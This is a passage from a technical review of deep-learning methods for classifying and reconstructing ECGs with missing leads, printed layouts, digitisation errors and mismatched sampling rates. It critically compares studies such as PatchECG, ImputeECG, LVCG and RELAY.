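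RELAY was not tested on printed layouts either. On a 3×4 page, leads in different columns cover different times, so RELAY's links between simultaneous segments would not connect the columns. Its network of segments would split into one piece per column, and these pieces would be combined only in the final average. A lead II rhythm strip would connect them, because it spans the whole recording.

### PatchECG step by step

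Zhang and colleagues published PatchECG in August 2025 and later revised it. Like RELAY, PatchECG leaves out missing signal, but it can also leave out part of a lead, which a printed page requires.

During training, PatchECG deletes one random stretch from each lead. A formula gives the start of the stretch and the range from which to draw its length. As printed, the formula makes the minimum length greater than the maximum whenever the stretch starts past the midpoint of the recording, so no valid length exists. The code must handle these cases differently, and anyone who wants to reproduce the training should check it.

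Deleting one stretch per lead during training also can't reproduce every printed layout. On a 6×2 page, each lead has a single gap, either before or after the visible part. On a 3×4 page, the most common layout, only the leads in the first and last columns have a single gap. The six leads in the middle columns are blank both before and after their 2.5 seconds, a pattern the training masks never produce.

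PatchECG next cuts each lead into patches of 64 values and marks what is observed and what is missing. It discards only the patches that are entirely missing. A small convolutional network then turns each remaining patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it.

Discarding patches means that a patch's place in the list no longer identifies its lead or time. PatchECG therefore adds two learned vectors to each patch, one for its lead and one for its position in time. Coppola and colleagues found that RELAY did better without this information. It lost 1.8 to 3.3 points when they included each segment's lead and 2.0 points when they included the order in time. However, their test labels covered only rhythm and conduction, whereas locating an infarction requires a model to distinguish V2 from aVF.

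PatchECG then divides the list of patches into four equal segments, reorders them and adds each vector in the reordered list to the vector originally in that position. It repeats this with eight segments and then sixteen, to bring together related patches that are far apart in the list. The order of the segments starts out unchanged and adjusts during training, after which it is the same for every ECG. Because the blank patches have already been removed, the second segment of a 3×4 page holds different leads and seconds from the second segment of a complete recording. A single fixed order is unlikely to suit both, so it is unclear how much this step contributes across layouts.

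Finally, the patches go through a three-layer transformer, a network in which every patch can draw on information from every other patch. An extra vector collects the result, and a last layer converts it into one score per diagnosis.

The number of patches depends on the sampling rate, which Zhang and colleagues do not state. At 500 Hz, each lead would have 5,000 values, enough for 78 full patches with 8 values left over. Twelve leads would give 936 patches. Each patch would cover 0.128 seconds, a little longer than a healthy QRS complex.

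A 3×4 page shows 1,250 values per lead, or 19.5 patches, so the borders between columns fall inside patches. A patch on a border is partly visible in the leads on both sides, and PatchECG keeps it in both. Each lead therefore has 20 patches, except those in the second column, which have 21. This gives 3 × (20 + 21 + 20 + 20) = 243 patches, or 26% of 936. The last patch of each lead in the second column contains 4 observed values out of 64.

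Leaving out patches also reduces computation. The transformer compares all pairs of patches, so 243 patches need about a fifteenth of the comparisons that 936 do. At 100 Hz, the other rate that PTB-XL supplies, a patch would cover 0.64 seconds, most of a heartbeat, and the 3×4 page would leave 54 patches out of 180. PatchECG would then represent the timing of each event much more coarsely.

### The seven-layout test

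Zhang and colleagues trained and tested PatchECG on 21,388 PTB-XL recordings. In each of five rounds, they used 80% of the data for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, with a different test set each time. The model had to assign 23 diagnostic subclasses, which are groups of related diagnoses such as infarctions of the front or lower wall of the heart. They tested it on six versions of the recordings that imitated page layouts and a seventh with random gaps.

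| Version | Share of the full signal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3×4 | 25% | 0.831 |
| 3×4 with lead II strip | 31% | 0.829 |
| 3×4 with lead II and V1 strips | 37.5% | 0.830 |
| 6×2 | 50% | 0.833 |
| 6×2 with lead II strip | 54% | 0.832 |
| 12×1 | 100% | 0.829 |
| Random gaps | varies | 0.835 |

PatchECG performed practically the same on every layout. Its scores on the best and worst layouts differed by 0.006, while its scores on a single layout varied by about 0.02 from round to round.

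The choice of patch encoder affected AUROC more than the layout did. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the convolutional encoder with a single layer of weights, AUROC fell to 0.790 on 6×2 pages and 0.780 on random gaps. When they instead used ECGFounder, a foundation model pretrained on about 10 million ECGs, and kept its weights fixed, AUROC rose to 0.879 and 0.872. These scores are 0.04 to 0.05 higher than with the convolutional encoder, a gain several times the whole range across layouts.

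Zhang and colleagues also compared PatchECG with three kinds of existing model:

- SimMTM, a general method for pretraining on time series, needs a complete input. They filled the gaps with zeros, KNN imputation or SAITS, and most of the average AUROCs lay between 0.750 and 0.775 whichever they used.
- Medformer, a transformer designed for medical signals, adds several kinds of noise during training. Its score rose as the layout became more complete, and on the 12×1 version it matched PatchECG.
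- TimeXer, a transformer designed for forecasting, uses the pattern of missing values as a second input next to the signal. It did worse on 3×4 pages than on 6×2 pages, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the longer gaps.

The SimMTM results don't show that imputation is useless for ECGs. The 12×1 version has no gaps to fill, so zeros, KNN and SAITS should all produce the same input and the same score. If SimMTM also scores below 0.8 there, the classifier is weak, and a better one might have shown differences between the three methods where segments are missing.

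### Stability at a modest level

A score that doesn't change with the layout is useful to a hospital whose archive mixes layouts. But it also means that PatchECG gained nothing from the extra signal in the 12×1 version, which contains four times as much as the 3×4 version. By contrast, the infarction models in *Integrating multimodal information in machine learning for classifying acute myocardial infarction* gained 1.7 points when their input grew from 2.5 to 10 seconds.

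The choice of labels could explain some of this. PTB-XL keeps its 12 rhythm labels, including atrial fibrillation, separate from the diagnostic subclasses. The PatchECG paper's title mentions arrhythmia detection, but the seven-layout test contains almost none of the diagnoses whose detection short leads should impair most. Many of the subclasses depend on the shape of the waves in particular leads, and a 3×4 page shows at least two beats of every lead at an ordinary heart rate. If those beats are enough to identify the subclasses, performance should stay the same across layouts.

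In that case, though, the line should be close to the best score possible with complete recordings, and it isn't. *ImputeECG* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of filling gaps with a network, also covers classification of PTB-XL's diagnostic subclasses. It reports its classifier's results on complete recordings and on pages with the gaps left unfilled.

| Version | PatchECG | Classifier of Fang and colleagues, gaps unfilled |
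|---|---|---|
| 3×4 | 0.831 | 0.704 |
| 6×2 | 0.833 | 0.874 |
| Complete | 0.829 | 0.924 |

The two groups used different networks and may have divided the data differently, so small gaps between the columns mean little. The gaps here are large, with PatchECG scoring 0.127 higher than the unprepared classifier on 3×4 pages and 0.095 lower on complete recordings. PatchECG also scored 0.041 lower on 6×2 pages. Even the version with the ECGFounder encoder, at about 0.88, only matches the unprepared classifier on 6×2 pages and scores well below it on complete recordings.

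One reason may be the training masks. If PatchECG deletes a stretch from every lead of every training recording, a complete ECG produces longer lists of patches than any it trained on. The highest score, on random gaps, is consistent with this, but the difference is far too small to prove it. Zhang and colleagues could check by including some complete recordings in the training data. Another reason may be that the encoder works on patches of only 64 values, while many ECG networks process the whole trace.

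For a hospital with only 3×4 printouts, PatchECG is clearly better than an ordinary classifier that has never trained on recordings with gaps, but few developers would now use such a classifier on printouts. In Boston, Sau and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on zero-padded 3×4 pages, and it came within 0.002 of the score for complete recordings, although its task was predicting time to death. It would be more useful to compare PatchECG with an ordinary network trained on the same randomly masked recordings, with zeros in the gaps. Comparing it with SimMTM is not a substitute, because most of SimMTM's scores are so low that any classifier of normal quality would beat it.

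A hospital that knows the layout of each ECG could also use one model for complete recordings and another for printouts. The layout is usually easy to find out, because software like that in *Digitizing Paper ECGs at Scale* identifies it automatically. A single model that accepts any input is easiest to justify for an archive with irregular gaps, caused for example by torn pages or by software that lost parts of a trace. The random-gaps version is the only one of the seven that tests such gaps.

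### Pages drawn and read back

Deleting segments from a clean recording adds no errors to the remaining voltages. To add realistic errors, Zhang and colleagues used ECG-Image-Kit to render the PTB-XL recordings as images of 3×4 pages with rotation, wrinkles and uneven lighting. They then converted the images back into signals with the digitiser that won the 2024 PhysioNet competition. The models had been trained only on the original signals, and the labels stayed the same.

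PatchECG again had the highest AUROC. TimeXer did well, the three filling methods were almost equal, and Medformer came last, even though it had matched PatchECG on complete recordings. Zhang and colleagues attribute Medformer's result to the amount of signal missing from a 3×4 page. They limited the test to that layout because their digitiser could not process the others accurately. Newer tools also handle 6×2 and 12×1 pages, so the same experiment is now possible with those layouts.

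Zhang and colleagues give the size of the test set as all 21,388 images, but their five rounds of testing use five of PTB-XL's ten parts, or about half the recordings. The number may describe the collection from which they took the test images. If they instead scored each trained model on all the images, most of the test pages would show heartbeats the model had trained on, and the AUROCs would be too high.

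Models that use the pattern of missing signal also depend on the digitiser to mark it correctly. PatchECG discards a patch only if all its values carry the code for "missing". If a digitiser writes zeros wherever it finds no trace, every patch counts as observed, and PatchECG processes the blank segments as flat lines, as a zero-padded network does. If stray marks on the paper produce a few false values in a blank area, the affected patches also stay in the input. Zhang and colleagues similarly attribute TimeXer's poor results on badly digitised pages from a Beijing hospital to an incorrect pattern of gaps.

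Simulated gaps also don't depend on the patient's heart. A program might blank V1 from second 7.5 in every recording, or place masks at random. When software digitizes paper ECGs, however, it loses the trace more often where tall QRS complexes run into the row above. Thickened heart muscle is one cause of tall complexes, so the signal is most likely to be missing in the patients who need it for their diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues describe a related error, in which overlapping traces leave distortions that the model can misclassify as a shifted ST segment.

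All the test recordings, including those drawn as pages, come from PTB-XL, like the training data, so the tests do not cover another hospital's patients or labelling habits. The AUROC of 0.83 therefore estimates how well PatchECG copes with missing signal in German recordings from 1989 to 1996. On digitised ECG images from 400 patients in Beijing, its AUROC for atrial fibrillation was 0.778.

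## Filling in missing leads and segments

PatchECG discards the gaps in a recording. The alternative is to estimate the missing voltages so a hospital can keep using a classifier trained on complete ECGs. Good estimates are possible because heartbeats repeat and the twelve leads measure overlapping parts of the same electrical activity. The limb-lead formulas recover some of the missing signal exactly, but the chest leads can only be approximated.

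### The heart as a moving arrow

At any instant, the heart's electrical activity acts roughly like a single arrow in space, whose length and direction change through the beat. Cardiologists call the path of its tip the vectorcardiogram. Each lead measures how far the arrow extends along that lead's own direction. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LVCG*, write this as

e(t) = u · v(t),

where v(t) is the arrow, u is the lead's direction and e(t) is its voltage. The arrow has three components: x runs from the patient's right to left, y from head to foot, and z between back and front.

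Three leads are enough to calculate the arrow if their directions do not all lie in one plane. The six limb leads do lie in one plane, so no combination of them gives z. A chest lead near the breastbone supplies it. With the standard directions that Huang and colleagues use, leads I, II and V2 predict a fourth lead at every instant:

V3 ≈ 0.49 × I + 0.06 × II + 0.68 × V2

This would be exact if a single arrow fully described the heart's electrical activity and everyone's electrodes sat at the standard angles. Presacan, Dorobanţiu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the feasibility of 12-lead electrocardiogram reconstruction from limited leads*, write that three components hold 98% of the information in healthy people's ECGs, but less in patients with heart disease. Each chest electrode also picks up activity from the muscle just beneath it, which the arrow does not describe, and the angles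 vary between people. *Reconstruction of 12-lead ECG*, a review, reports that predictions of the missing leads became less accurate when researchers used fewer measured leads. The average correlation with the true leads fell from 0.994 to 0.983 for formulas fitted to one patient, and from 0.963 to 0.926 for formulas fitted to a population.

### What a printed page shows of the arrow

A 3×4 page without rhythm strips shows only limb leads for the first five seconds, so z is absent. For the last five seconds it shows only chest leads, which all have the same small y component, so small errors in their voltages become errors many times larger in y. A lead II strip supplies y in the second half but adds nothing to the first. A V1 strip supplies z in the first half. A page with both strips shows all three components throughout, which should help reconstruction more than you would expect from 15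 extra lead-seconds.

Without the V1 strip, software has to fill in the first five seconds of the chest leads from later heartbeats. The simplest method, which *ECGrecover* (2024) attributes to Badilini and colleagues, copies the visible signal into the gaps. This works if all the beats look alike. But if a premature beat occurs at second 4, the copied chest beats will look normal, because the page has no chest-lead signal from that beat. If a tear removes every lead for that second, the timing of the premature beat is lost too.

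Lasting changes are easier to recover. An ST segment that stays raised in V3 appears in the 2.5 seconds of V3 on the page. But if the V3 electrode came loose and the whole lead is missing, the formula above cannot recover a change confined to V3, because it only blends the other leads.

### ImputeECG

Fang and colleagues built ImputeECG to fill the gaps in printed layouts and the segments that digitisers lose. Its input has 24 rows of 5,000 values. Twelve rows hold the ECG, with zeros in the gaps, and the other twelve mark which values are missing, so the network can distinguish a gap from a flat line. The network cuts the recording into 100 pieces of 0.1 seconds, each covering all twelve leads. Twelve transformer layers process these pieces, and eight more convert the result back into voltages. The software then restores every measured value, so only the gaps contain estimates.

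Fang and colleagues trained the model on three versions of each PTB-XL recording: a 3×4 page, a 6×2 page and a 12×1 page with short gaps in individual leads. They also added gaps at random. The average absolute error in the missing stretches was 0.190 for 3×4 pages, 0.211 for 6×2 pages and 0.099 for the short gaps, 42% to 51% below the best of four earlier methods.

The error was higher on 6×2 pages than on 3×4 pages, although 6×2 pages show twice as much signal. A possible explanation is that both layouts show limb leads in the first half and chest leads in the second, so both lack the same components of the heart's electrical vector at the same times. A 3×4 page has extra gaps, but these are easier to fill using the limb-lead formulas or neighbouring chest leads, so they lower its average error.

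The units of these errors are doubtful. Fang and colleagues write that the PTB-XL signals kept their original amplitudes, which implies millivolts. But in the normal PTB-XL recordings that Presacan and colleagues tested, the standard deviation of a lead was only 0.12 to 0.24 millivolts, so an average error of 0.19 would be about as large as the error from predicting a flat line. On CPSC2018, a Chinese collection, the 3×4 error was 0.049 on signals reportedly scaled to a standard deviation of 1, which is implausibly small. Both numbers would make sense if the descriptions of the two datasets' scaling were swapped. The percentage improvements still hold, but the lower error on CPSC2018 isn't evidence that ImputeECG works better there.

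A reconstruction can resemble the true signal and still lead to a wrong diagnosis, so Fang and colleagues tested diagnosis separately. For each collection, they trained a classifier on its recordings without simulated gaps, kept it fixed, and scored its predictions against the collection's diagnostic labels. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Input to the classifier | PTB-XL, 3×4 | PTB-XL, 6×2 | CPSC2018, 3×4 | CPSC2018, 6×2 |
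|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros in the gaps | 70.4 | 87.4 | 89.0 | 93.7 |
| Weakest of four earlier methods | 88.8 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Best of four earlier methods | 90.9 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| ImputeECG | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| Complete recording | 92.4 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.0 |

On 3×4 pages from PTB-XL, ImputeECG recovered all but 0.1 of the 22 points lost when the gaps were filled with zeros. ImputeECG cannot add information about the patient, so the page must already have contained nearly everything this classifier uses. A classifier trained on pages with gaps might therefore do as well, but Fang and colleagues did not train one. They also report only averages over all labels, which could hide a loss in one disease. Their PTB-XL test used 71 labels, while Zhang's group tested PatchECG on 23, so the two models can be compared only roughly.

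Fang and colleagues also applied ImputeECG to 43,633 ECGs digitised from images in Kailuan, a Chinese cohort of people attending health examinations. They had no complete originals for comparison, so they tested how well networks estimated sex and age before and after the gaps were filled. Filling the gaps raised the AUROC for sex from 0.826 to 0.858 and cut the average error in age from 10.7 to 9.9 years. Before filling, the age estimates were worse than giving everyone the average age. They did not test the detection of heart disease in this cohort.

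### Why filling sometimes gains nothing

In the PatchECG study, imputation barely outperformed filling the gaps with zeros, but the classifier was weak enough to hide any benefit. Fang and colleagues' PTB-XL classifier was strong but had not been trained on long blanks, so even the weakest method gained 18 points.

Filling gaps with zeros did much less harm on CPSC2018. Fang and colleagues padded its recordings shorter than ten seconds with zeros, so their classifier had probably trained on some flat stretches. The dataset's nine rhythm and conduction labels may also be easier to recognise from short leads. On 6×2 pages, all four earlier methods scored lower than zero-filling. A mediocre estimate of the missing signal can do more harm than a blank when the classifier tolerates blanks.

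Filling recovers almost nothing when the gaps are short. In 12×1 recordings with only short gaps, replacing the gaps with zeros lowered performance by 0.5 points on PTB-XL and 0.3 on CPSC2018. Retraining can also remove most of the loss, as it did for mortality prediction in Boston, so filling is most useful to a hospital that cannot retrain its classifier. None of these groups compared filling with retraining on the same pages and diagnoses.

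### How many leads are enough

When a loose electrode or a wearable device leaves out whole leads, the result depends on which ones remain. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmark of reduced-lead configurations for 12-lead ECG reconstruction*, tested all 4,094 ways of keeping 1 to 11 leads of the PTB-XL recordings. For each subset, they trained two linear models and a small convolutional network to rebuild the other leads, and for 32 of the subsets they also trained a transformer. A fixed classifier, trained on real 12-lead ECGs, then sorted the rebuilt recordings into five broad diagnostic groups.

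The metric was F1, which combines the share of cases the classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and has a perfect score of 1. The classifier reached 0.675 on the real recordings. Averaged over all subsets of a given size, F1 was 0.408 with one lead, 0.631 with four and 0.659 with six. A well-chosen subset needs fewer leads. For example, II, aVR and V2 reached 0.654, or 97% of the full score, as expected from the arrow for two limb leads and a chest lead.

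The number of leads can overstate how much information they contain, however. Zhang, Cai and colleagues recommend I, II, aVR and aVF for community screening, but these four leads contain only two independent signals. This set scored 0.629 with the same network. For infarction, F1 rose from 0.313 with lead II to 0.533 with aVR and aVF, then to 0.599 with II, aVR and V2. The researchers attribute the first increase to a chest lead, but aVR and aVF are both limb leads.

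Zhang, Cai and colleagues then applied the models, without retraining, to two Chinese collections, CPSC2018 and Chapman-Shaoxing. On Chapman-Shaoxing, accuracy again levelled off at about three leads, but the best subsets changed. At each subset size from two leads upward, the top three subsets on PTB-XL and on Chapman-Shaoxing had at most one in common. The researchers attribute this to a different mix of diseases and labels. Chance probably contributed too, because picking the best of hundreds of similar subsets on one test set favours those that scored well by luck. This would also explain why the best eight-lead subset on PTB-XL scored 0.680, higher than the complete recordings did.

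The three recommended lead sets kept 83% to 91% of their PTB-XL score on CPSC2018 and 94% to 99% on Chapman-Shaoxing. The 99% is for the single-lead set, V6, which had a low score on PTB-XL. These percentages leave out infarction and thickened heart muscle. CPSC2018 has no labels for either, and on Chapman-Shaoxing their F1 was only about 0.3. Infarction is much rarer in Chapman-Shaoxing than in PTB-XL (4.3% of recordings against 25.1%), which lowers F1 even if the classifier ranks patients equally well.

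*BiMa-ECGSR* (Lomoio, Veltri and Guzzi, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer network and a classifier trained only on real PTB-XL ECGs. The classifier's AUROC was 0.912 on real recordings, 0.908 on recordings rebuilt from I, II, V1 and V4, and 0.843 on those rebuilt from lead II. In two outside collections, from Georgia in the United States and from China, its AUROC on recordings rebuilt from three or four leads was within 0.004 of its AUROC on real ones.

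An earlier paper, *Convolutional neural network (CNN)-enabled electrocardiogram (ECG) analysis* (Saglietto, Baccega and colleagues, 2024), trained a separate classifier for each set of leads instead of reconstructing the missing ones. The average AUROC over 20 diagnoses was 0.932 with twelve leads, 0.906 with I and II, and 0.851 with lead I alone. The losses again depend on which components of the arrow are missing. Adding lead II, which supplies y, raised the AUROC for infarction of the heart's lower wall from 0.716 to 0.933. Adding V2, which supplies z, raised it for infarction of the front wall from 0.832 to 0.949.

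### LVCG and misplaced electrodes

LVCG, the model of Huang and colleagues, represents the ECG as a single moving arrow, the heart's electrical vector. It calculates the arrow from the available leads, splits its path into heartbeats and compresses each beat into 256 numbers. Its AUROC barely changed between twelve leads and three. With 1% of the training labels, it averaged 67.3% over six label sets, against 63.8% for HeartLang, the best earlier method. With all the labels, HeartLang scored higher, at 84.6% to LVCG's 80.5%. This may be because a single arrow discards local chest signals that a classifier can learn to use only with many examples.

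The calculation needs at least three simultaneous leads that do not lie in one plane. The first half of a 3×4 page without a chest-lead strip does not provide them. The reconstructions are also too coarse for diagnosing infarction. With three input leads, the average error in the ST level was 0.20 millivolts, or 2 mm on paper.

To imitate misplaced electrodes, Huang and colleagues rotated the lead directions that LVCG uses and left the ECGs unchanged. The average AUROC, again with 1% of the labels, was 67.55% without rotation, 67.56% at 10°, 67.39% at 30° and 51.73% at 150°. This is a weak test of misplacement because rotating all the directions together mainly turns the calculated path without changing its shape, whereas a technician who places V1 and V2 too high changes only two of the twelve leads. Huang and colleagues call for tests on recordings with documented misplacement.

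### Normal-looking beats in place of abnormal ones

When the visible leads are compatible with several different beats, a network trained to minimise its average error does best by predicting roughly the average of those beats. If most training tracings are normal, that average will look normal too.

Presacan and colleagues showed this flattening in 952 normal PTB-XL recordings. Their network rebuilt the other leads from lead I, and the results looked like real ECGs. In V3, however, the height of the main upward spike had a standard deviation of 0.13 millivolts, compared with 0.48 in the real recordings. The network made small spikes too tall and tall ones too small, and the true height explained 92% of the variation in the error. Adding lead II helped little, as expected, because neither lead has a z component.

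They argue that an infarction at right angles to the input lead would therefore be reconstructed with a normal ST segment. They trained and tested only on normal ECGs, so they did not check this. The closest test is the benchmark of Zhang, Cai and colleagues, whose training data included infarctions. When the measured leads were reduced from eleven to lead II alone, F1 fell from 0.846 to 0.791 for normal recordings and from 0.653 to 0.313 for infarction. This fits the idea that reconstruction turns infarctions into normal beats, but missing information must explain part of the loss, since the lead I classifier of Saglietto and colleagues, which used no reconstruction, also did badly on some infarctions. A direct test would take infarctions that a classifier detects from the measured leads alone and count how many it misses after reconstruction.

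Common similarity measures can miss the problem. A correlation stays the same if every wave shrinks to half its height. Lomoio and colleagues also scaled each lead to a standard deviation of 1 before training and scoring, which removes most differences in height between patients. Correlation can also be higher for an averaged signal than for a single possible one. They ran a diffusion model, which generates signals from random noise, in two ways. A single step, which estimates the average of the possible signals, gave a correlation of 0.903 with the true leads. Six steps, which produce one possible signal, gave 0.862. That signal may have a realistic height but can still show a beat the patient never had.

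*Pathology-Aware Multi-View Contrastive Learning for Patient-Independent ECG Reconstruction* (2026) describes a way to preserve signs of disease by building knowledge of disease into the reconstruction. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Lead ECG Reconstruction from Lead I* describes rebuilt leads as mainly useful for triage and monitoring, not full diagnosis. Fang and colleagues call for uncertainty estimates and safety tests for each disease. Because ImputeECG leaves measured values unchanged, a hospital could display the estimated segments in another colour, as in the method's example plots.

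## Digital recordings from other devices and hospitals

A complete ten-second, twelve-lead ECG can still differ from a model's training data because another machine recorded it or another hospital's doctors labelled it. The simplest difference between machines is their sampling rate, the number of voltage values they store per second.

### Why the sampling rate matters

A convolutional network takes a list of values as input, and each of its filters is a short list of weights that slides along them. A filter with 15 weights always covers 15 values, which last 30 milliseconds at 500 Hz and 60 milliseconds at 250 Hz. If every training recording was sampled at 500 Hz, the weights fit waves with 500 values per second, and the input doesn't indicate when a new recording has a different rate.

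Suppose a hospital feeds 250 Hz recordings to such a network without converting them. The patient's heart beats 60 times a minute and each QRS complex lasts 100 milliseconds, so the beats are 250 values apart and each complex is 25 values wide. At 500 Hz, 250 values last half a second and 25 values last 50 milliseconds. The input therefore looks like a heart that beats 120 times a minute, with QRS complexes half as wide as they should be. In general,

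apparent heart rate = true heart rate × (model's sampling rate ÷ recording's sampling rate)

apparent duration = true duration × (recording's sampling rate ÷ model's sampling rate)

The opposite mistake is just as harmful. A 1,000 Hz recording of the same patient would appear to show 30 beats a minute and a QRS complex of 200 milliseconds, which suggests a very slow heart rate with a conduction block. The voltages are correct in both cases, so a plot without a time scale would not reveal the problem.

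It is easy to get a dataset's sampling rate wrong. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, give the sampling rate of PTB-XL as 1,000 Hz, although its files have 500 or 100 values per second. A developer who trusted that figure and kept every fourth value of the 500 Hz files to reach 250 Hz would get 125 Hz instead, and every heart rate would look doubled.

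### What resampling can restore

Resampling calculates the voltages at a different set of evenly spaced times. To turn a 250 Hz recording into a 500 Hz one, software fits a smooth curve through the values and takes twice as many points from it. The beats in the example are then 500 values apart, and the network's filters match the waves' length in values again.

The curve cannot restore fast detail because a recording can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate, such as 125 Hz for a 250 Hz recording and 75 Hz for a 150 Hz one. Since diagnostic information mostly lies below 100 Hz, starting from 250 Hz should lose little of it and starting from 150 Hz somewhat more. Reducing the rate can also create false frequencies unless the software first filters out those that the lower rate cannot represent. At 150 values per second, a 90 Hz ripple looks like one at 60 Hz, the frequency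 of mains interference in North America.

Resampling also doesn't undo the filtering done inside the machines. Machines from two manufacturers may both store 500 values per second but remove slow drift and muscle noise differently, and strong filtering of slow drift can shift the ST segment.

In *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such differences. They trained two networks, called DeepECG, on about a million ECGs from the Montreal Heart Institute, and wrote software to prepare recordings from elsewhere. The software removes drift below 1 Hz if the drift dominates the signal, suppresses interference at single frequencies, and rescales the voltages to the Montreal range. This raised the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.995 on recordings from a Canadian study of ageing and from 0.813 to 0.988 on UK Biobank, a British volunteer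 cohort.

However, the largest gain in AUROC, from 0.741 to 0.992, came on Montreal's own recordings, and the only processing described for these in the methods section is a conversion to millivolts. Either a difference in units lowered the network's AUROC by 0.25, or the comparison included a step missing from the methods section. The gains are therefore weak evidence about machine filters in particular, but they show that a model can fail on complete recordings for reasons unrelated to the patients. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues also found that two rival models, ECGFounder and ECG-FM, did better when the signals were upsampled to 500 Hz.

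### Networks tested at lower rates

Retraining a network at a lower sampling rate measures how much useful information that rate preserves. A hospital that cannot retrain its model instead needs an experiment that keeps the network fixed and changes only the recordings.

Fall, Granese and colleagues (2025), in *IKrNet*, ran the fixed-network experiment on recordings from 990 healthy volunteers who took sotalol, a heart drug that lengthens the ventricles' electrical recovery. Portable monitors recorded their ECGs at 500 Hz, and the networks classified ten-second recordings as before or after the dose. The researchers reduced the test recordings to one of seven rates between 150 and 425 Hz, then interpolated them back to 500 Hz. This kept the time scale correct, so the experiment measures the effect of lost detail rather than of unconverted input.

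They compared DenseNet, an existing network for this task, with their own IKrNet, which runs four sets of filters side by side. The first filters in each set cover between 0.03 and 0.25 seconds. They trained each network on either 6,315 clean ECGs hand-picked by cardiologists or 61,544 ordinary ones, then repeated the training with extra copies of the recordings that had been passed through lower sampling rates. The table gives the accuracy in percent on ordinary recordings from other volunteers.

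| Network and training recordings | Trained at 500 Hz only, tested at 150 Hz | Trained at 500 Hz only, tested at 500 Hz | Trained with lower-rate copies, tested at 150 Hz | Trained with lower-rate copies, tested at 500 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, hand-picked | 63.0 | 79.7 | 67.0 | 84.8 |
| IKrNet, hand-picked | 81.4 | 88.5 | 86.0 | 88.1 |
| DenseNet, ordinary | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 91.9 |
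| IKrNet, ordinary | 90.3 | 94.4 | 92.5 | 94.0 |

Models trained only at 500 Hz lose 2.6 to 16.7 points at 150 Hz. Most of the loss occurs below 250 Hz, as expected from the 100 Hz rule of thumb. For example, IKrNet trained on ordinary recordings still reached 93.5% at 250 Hz.

DenseNet's 16.7-point loss apparently arose because the network treated smoother waves as a sign of the drug. The published precision and recall imply that it wrongly detected the drug in about 38% of the drug-free recordings at 500 Hz and about 74% at 150 Hz, while still detecting nearly all the recordings made after a dose. Missing information is a poor explanation, because the drug mainly lengthens a slow phase of the heartbeat, which a 150 Hz recording captures well. A new threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy, but a hospital would need its own labelled recordings to choose one.

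Training on copies of the recordings at lower sampling rates reduced IKrNet's performance drop. It did not reduce the drop for DenseNet trained on hand-picked recordings, which still lost 17.8 points. Training DenseNet on ordinary recordings helped far more, perhaps because they were noisier and more varied, or because there were ten times as many.

All four versions of IKrNet scored lower at 215 Hz than at 180 Hz, on both the hand-picked and the ordinary test recordings. Lost detail can't explain this, because a 215 Hz recording can represent everything that a 180 Hz one can. The conversion itself must have altered the signals in some way that affects the network, so a hospital should test its model with the same resampling software that it will use in practice.

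Abuzied, Abd-Eltawab and colleagues (2025), in *ECGXtract*, instead retrained their small convolutional networks, which estimate standard measurements such as heart rate and QRS width from PTB-XL recordings. For eight measurements, the correlation with a commercial program's values was about the same at 100 Hz as at 500 Hz, and training took 9 minutes rather than 17. They conclude that 100 Hz is enough.

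This experiment was very unlikely to find a loss at 100 Hz. The researchers had already removed all frequencies above 40 Hz, and a 100 Hz recording can represent frequencies up to 50 Hz. The networks were also too imprecise to reveal small differences. Even at 500 Hz, their heart rate estimates had a correlation of only 0.885 with the reference.

RELAY, the model of Coppola and colleagues, provides somewhat better evidence for low sampling rates. It removes frequencies above 47 Hz and converts every recording to 100 Hz, yet with twelve leads it ranked in the middle of the eight models compared. A network trained at 100 Hz therefore seems able to make most of the common diagnoses, though the eight models differ in many other ways.

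### Handheld recorders and patches

A handheld recorder or an adhesive patch changes the number of leads, the electrode positions, the electronics and the noise all at once. In their simulation, Coppola and colleagues deleted leads from hospital recordings, which imitates only the first of these changes. They also tested RELAY and the seven comparison models on recordings from two real devices.

The CinC 2017 collection has 8,528 recordings from a handheld device that approximates lead I. The Icentia11k collection comes from a chest patch, and the researchers drew 58,657 ten-second windows from its 11,000 patients. All the models had learned their diagnoses from complete PTB-XL recordings and received no further training. The device labels cover only normal rhythm and rhythm disorders. The table gives the average AUROC in percent.

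| Model | Handheld recorder | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| RELAY | 87.6 | 81.5 |
| ECG-JEPA | 80.8 | 70.4 |
| ECGFounder | 80.6 | 63.2 |
| MERL | 63.5 | 48.1 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 61.2 | 57.2 |
| ECG-CPC | 59.4 | 56.6 |
| ST-MEM | 49.9 | 67.1 |
| ECGFM-KED | 41.3 | 49.3 |

ECG-CPC had the highest average with twelve leads but ranked sixth of eight on both devices. Rankings on complete hospital recordings are evidently a poor guide to which model will work on a device.

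The patch's lead matches none of the standard twelve, a problem that hospital recordings do not have. Most of the models have a fixed input slot for each lead, so someone has to choose a slot for the patch signal. The researchers tried every slot. On the same signal, ST-MEM scored 50.0% with the lead III slot and 82.0% with the V4 slot. ECGFounder ranged from 51.6% to 73.9%. RELAY doesn't use lead names, so it scored 81.5% every time. ST-MEM in its best slot was slightly better than RELAY, but finding that slot requires labelled recordings from the device.

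Coppola and colleagues also tested whether an alarm threshold set on PTB-XL still works on the devices. For each model, they chose a threshold that correctly cleared 90% of the PTB-XL patients without atrial fibrillation. On the handheld recordings, four of the seven rival models flagged almost everyone, and the other three detected at most 11% of the cases. RELAY detected 98.7% of the cases but cleared only 41.4% of the other recordings, giving false alarms on the rest. It did better on the patch, detecting 94.1% and clearing 72.9%.

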